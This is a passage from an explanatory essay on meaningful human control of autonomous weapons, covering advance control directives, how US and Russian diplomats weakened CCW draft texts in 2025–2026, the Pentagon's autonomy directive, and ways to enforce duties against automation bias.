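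Buyers may have more influence over this than they realise. An army that doesn't ask for a camera picture beside the label, for example, probably won't get one. A March 2026 SIPRI briefing, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), covers procurement, when forces specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews.

A life-cycle rule needs to specify who must ask each question and who must receive the answer if it is to close the gap between engineers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described. The December draft partly does this by stating that commanders and operators should understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations.

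### Authorising actions in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes recording such earlier decisions in "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would think through a future situation calmly and authorise the weapon's actions beforehand. Devitt intends the directives for operations too fast for people to follow and for those so slow that nobody could keep concentrating.

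A directive for the sergeant's gun might allow it to fire by itself between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., over the sea, at small, fast objects, up to ten times, as long as the flight list showed no friendly aircraft. Outside those conditions, it would need her approval for each shot. The air ambulance arrived at dusk, outside the permitted hours, so it would have survived if she had hesitated, but it would still have been shot down if she had approved the label out of habit.

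The Israeli army also reportedly authorised the use of Lavender in advance, but the officers described no fixed threshold and no date when the approval would lapse. A directive could easily include both, along with the tests that justified the approval.

The medical comparison has weak points. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander who issues a directive decides what happens to other people, who haven't agreed to it. Doctors can also interpret a patient's wishes when something unexpected happens, but a gun can only apply the conditions it has. A commander therefore has to foresee more than a patient does, or set limits so narrow that little can happen that he didn't foresee.

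### When an earlier decision can replace a later one

In 2025, the Chair of the UN group asked governments whether people can control a weapon indirectly, before it selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The answer depends largely on how long the facts behind the earlier decision stay true.

Suppose that something the commander didn't plan for, such as an air ambulance, enters the gun's area once every 50 hours on average, at random. The chance that nothing of the kind has happened after *T* hours is

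e^(−*T*/50)

That is 98% after one hour, 62% after a day and 3% after a week. A commander who closes the airspace and switches the gun on for an hour has a fairly good claim to have judged the situation in which it fires. After a week, he almost certainly has not judged that situation. A time limit therefore reduces the number of wrong shots and makes the original decision more relevant to each shot.

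Some facts that determine whether an attack is lawful arise only after the commander has decided to launch it. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after the launch, and the law of armed conflict then forbids attacking him. Civilians may walk into a street that was empty an hour earlier. The commander's decision could account for such changes only if the weapon reliably recognised them, and a record of destroying vehicles wouldn't show that it did. This is a good reason for the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

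An earlier decision can therefore almost completely replace the operator's judgement in a closed stretch of sea, but not in a town, where the facts that make an attack lawful may change every few minutes.

### What the December 2025 draft said

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep a weapon's use and effects within international law. The phrase sets no minimum level of control. Diplomats could agree on it partly because states that want a human to approve every shot and states that accept a human decision at launch can both call their practice appropriate to the context.

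The draft lists more specific measures under the phrase. Besides the limits described above, it says that a responsible chain of command should operate these weapons and that a human should assess the legal obligations. States should also "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They should provide understandable interfaces, and training that explains what a weapon can't do. The draft uses "should" for most of these measures, and the group had agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was.

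The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* reports that in September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other states called an earlier version a sufficient basis for negotiations. Britain didn't join them.

The December draft didn't use the words "predictable" or "reliable", but a later version did. On 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep the provisions on making autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Two days later, the Chair circulated another revision. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further deletions (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). South Korea, France and Canada said they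 could accept it as it stood.

### What states cut in September 2026

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a *Washington Post* report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. On the last day, they reportedly removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The group then adopted its report by consensus.

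Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms most of these cuts and lists others. The adopted report no longer refers to explainability, traceability, design or development, and it covers only international humanitarian law instead of international law in general. Neither account lists the clause on automation bias as deleted.

Dropping the word "reliable" may matter less than it seems, because a duty to use reliable weapons would have meant little unless it specified the conditions in which they must be reliable. The word might even have encouraged over-reliance if crews took it as an official guarantee.

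The review of targets was a more serious loss, because it would have required a person to look at something other than the weapon's average performance. It could have become a formality, like B.'s 20-second reviews, but a lawyer could at least have asked who had reviewed a target and what they had seen. Dropping design and development is also a loss, because a missing test is easiest to add at those stages.

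A smaller change bears directly on trust. The December draft said states should ensure that commanders and operators *understood* a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the Chair explained that the new text required only that these *can* be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. His summary of the adopted report uses the same wording, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An army could meet that standard by providing a good manual, even if the operators never read it.

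According to the Chair, the report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair explained that the report also still characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a force probably couldn't avoid the rules by saying that its drones normally wait for approval if changing their settings would let them attack without it.

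The Chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. This leaves unclear whether the drone swarm Just Security described could hunt for tanks that had left their formation.

Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that weapons may act autonomously within parameters a person authorised beforehand. Devitt's directives would fit this reading, but so would a vague order to attack anything that looks hostile.

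### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's rules are in some ways stricter than the text US diplomats helped to weaken. Under the 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, the armed forces must test these systems under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. After software changes, testers must retest the system to check that its safety features still work.

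The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, that show the system's status and that provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. These rules would have helped the sergeant if the testers had thought of helicopters as well as enemy drones. They set no standard for how often an operator must catch a wrong label.

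Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces first use it. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and similar threats. The exemption would probably cover the sergeant's gun. It makes sense given the need for speed, but it means that people outside the programme need not double-check the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado.

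IANS reports that by late September the Pentagon had not released the updated directive that the White House ordered in June. The directive is internal policy rather than a treaty, so an administration can change it on its own, and the present requirements may not last.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

Governments met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the September report. Support for a treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

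Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve anything. Its representative said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the US delegation had already rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American representatives argued that existing law doesn't require the stricter formulas and that these could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. No treaty uses those words, and a fixed rule could prevent a useful defence against fast missiles. But a complacent operator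 is usually sincere, as the sergeant was when she believed that her gun was right. Good faith is therefore a weak test for over-reliance, and any protection would have to come from the word "care".

Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. It told other states in September that human control is important, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, Russia could count the decision to launch a V2U without a modem as human control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, which may be true of accurate weapons with narrow limits.

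*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft had become a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

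The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

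Because the CCW works by consensus, any party can block the result again in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to act elsewhere. A treaty outside the CCW could contain much stricter limits, but the United States and Russia would be unlikely to join. It might still influence them, because any of their allies that joined, and companies in the member countries, would have to follow it.

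### Enforcing a duty to counter automation bias

If a future protocol required states to mitigate automation bias, a government could claim to comply by putting a warning on the screen, although warnings alone did little in the spacecraft experiment.

The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires makers of high-risk AI to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such systems too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that this duty will be easy to enforce. They argue that over-reliance also comes from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that a duty focused on makers and awareness doesn't adequately address these causes. They suggest basing technical standards on research into how people work with AI.

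B.'s case shows that an operator's awareness can achieve little. He would have passed any test of awareness, because he knew that he added nothing to Lavender's decisions, but he still approved the targets.

The UN draft is better worded in one respect, because it addresses the bias itself and not just awareness of it. But it says only that states "should" act "as much as possible", while regulators can impose fines under the AI Act.

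A duty would be easier to enforce if it required a measurable result. States could agree, for example, that crews must catch at least 70 of 100 wrong labels planted in recorded tracks. A crew that catches 80% of wrong labels in the long run would fail this test less than 1% of the time. One that catches 60% would pass about one time in 40, and one that catches half would almost never pass. The rule would also need to limit how many correct labels a crew may reject, or a crew could pass by rejecting every label.

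Armies could still cheat by planting errors that are easy to catch or by testing only their best crews, and few would let a rival's inspectors watch. The December draft leaves each state to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms. Even so, if the sergeant's army had to keep its test results, investigators of the air ambulance's destruction could ask for her crew's last score and for the gun's tests on helicopters, and the army would have to admit it if it had run neither test.
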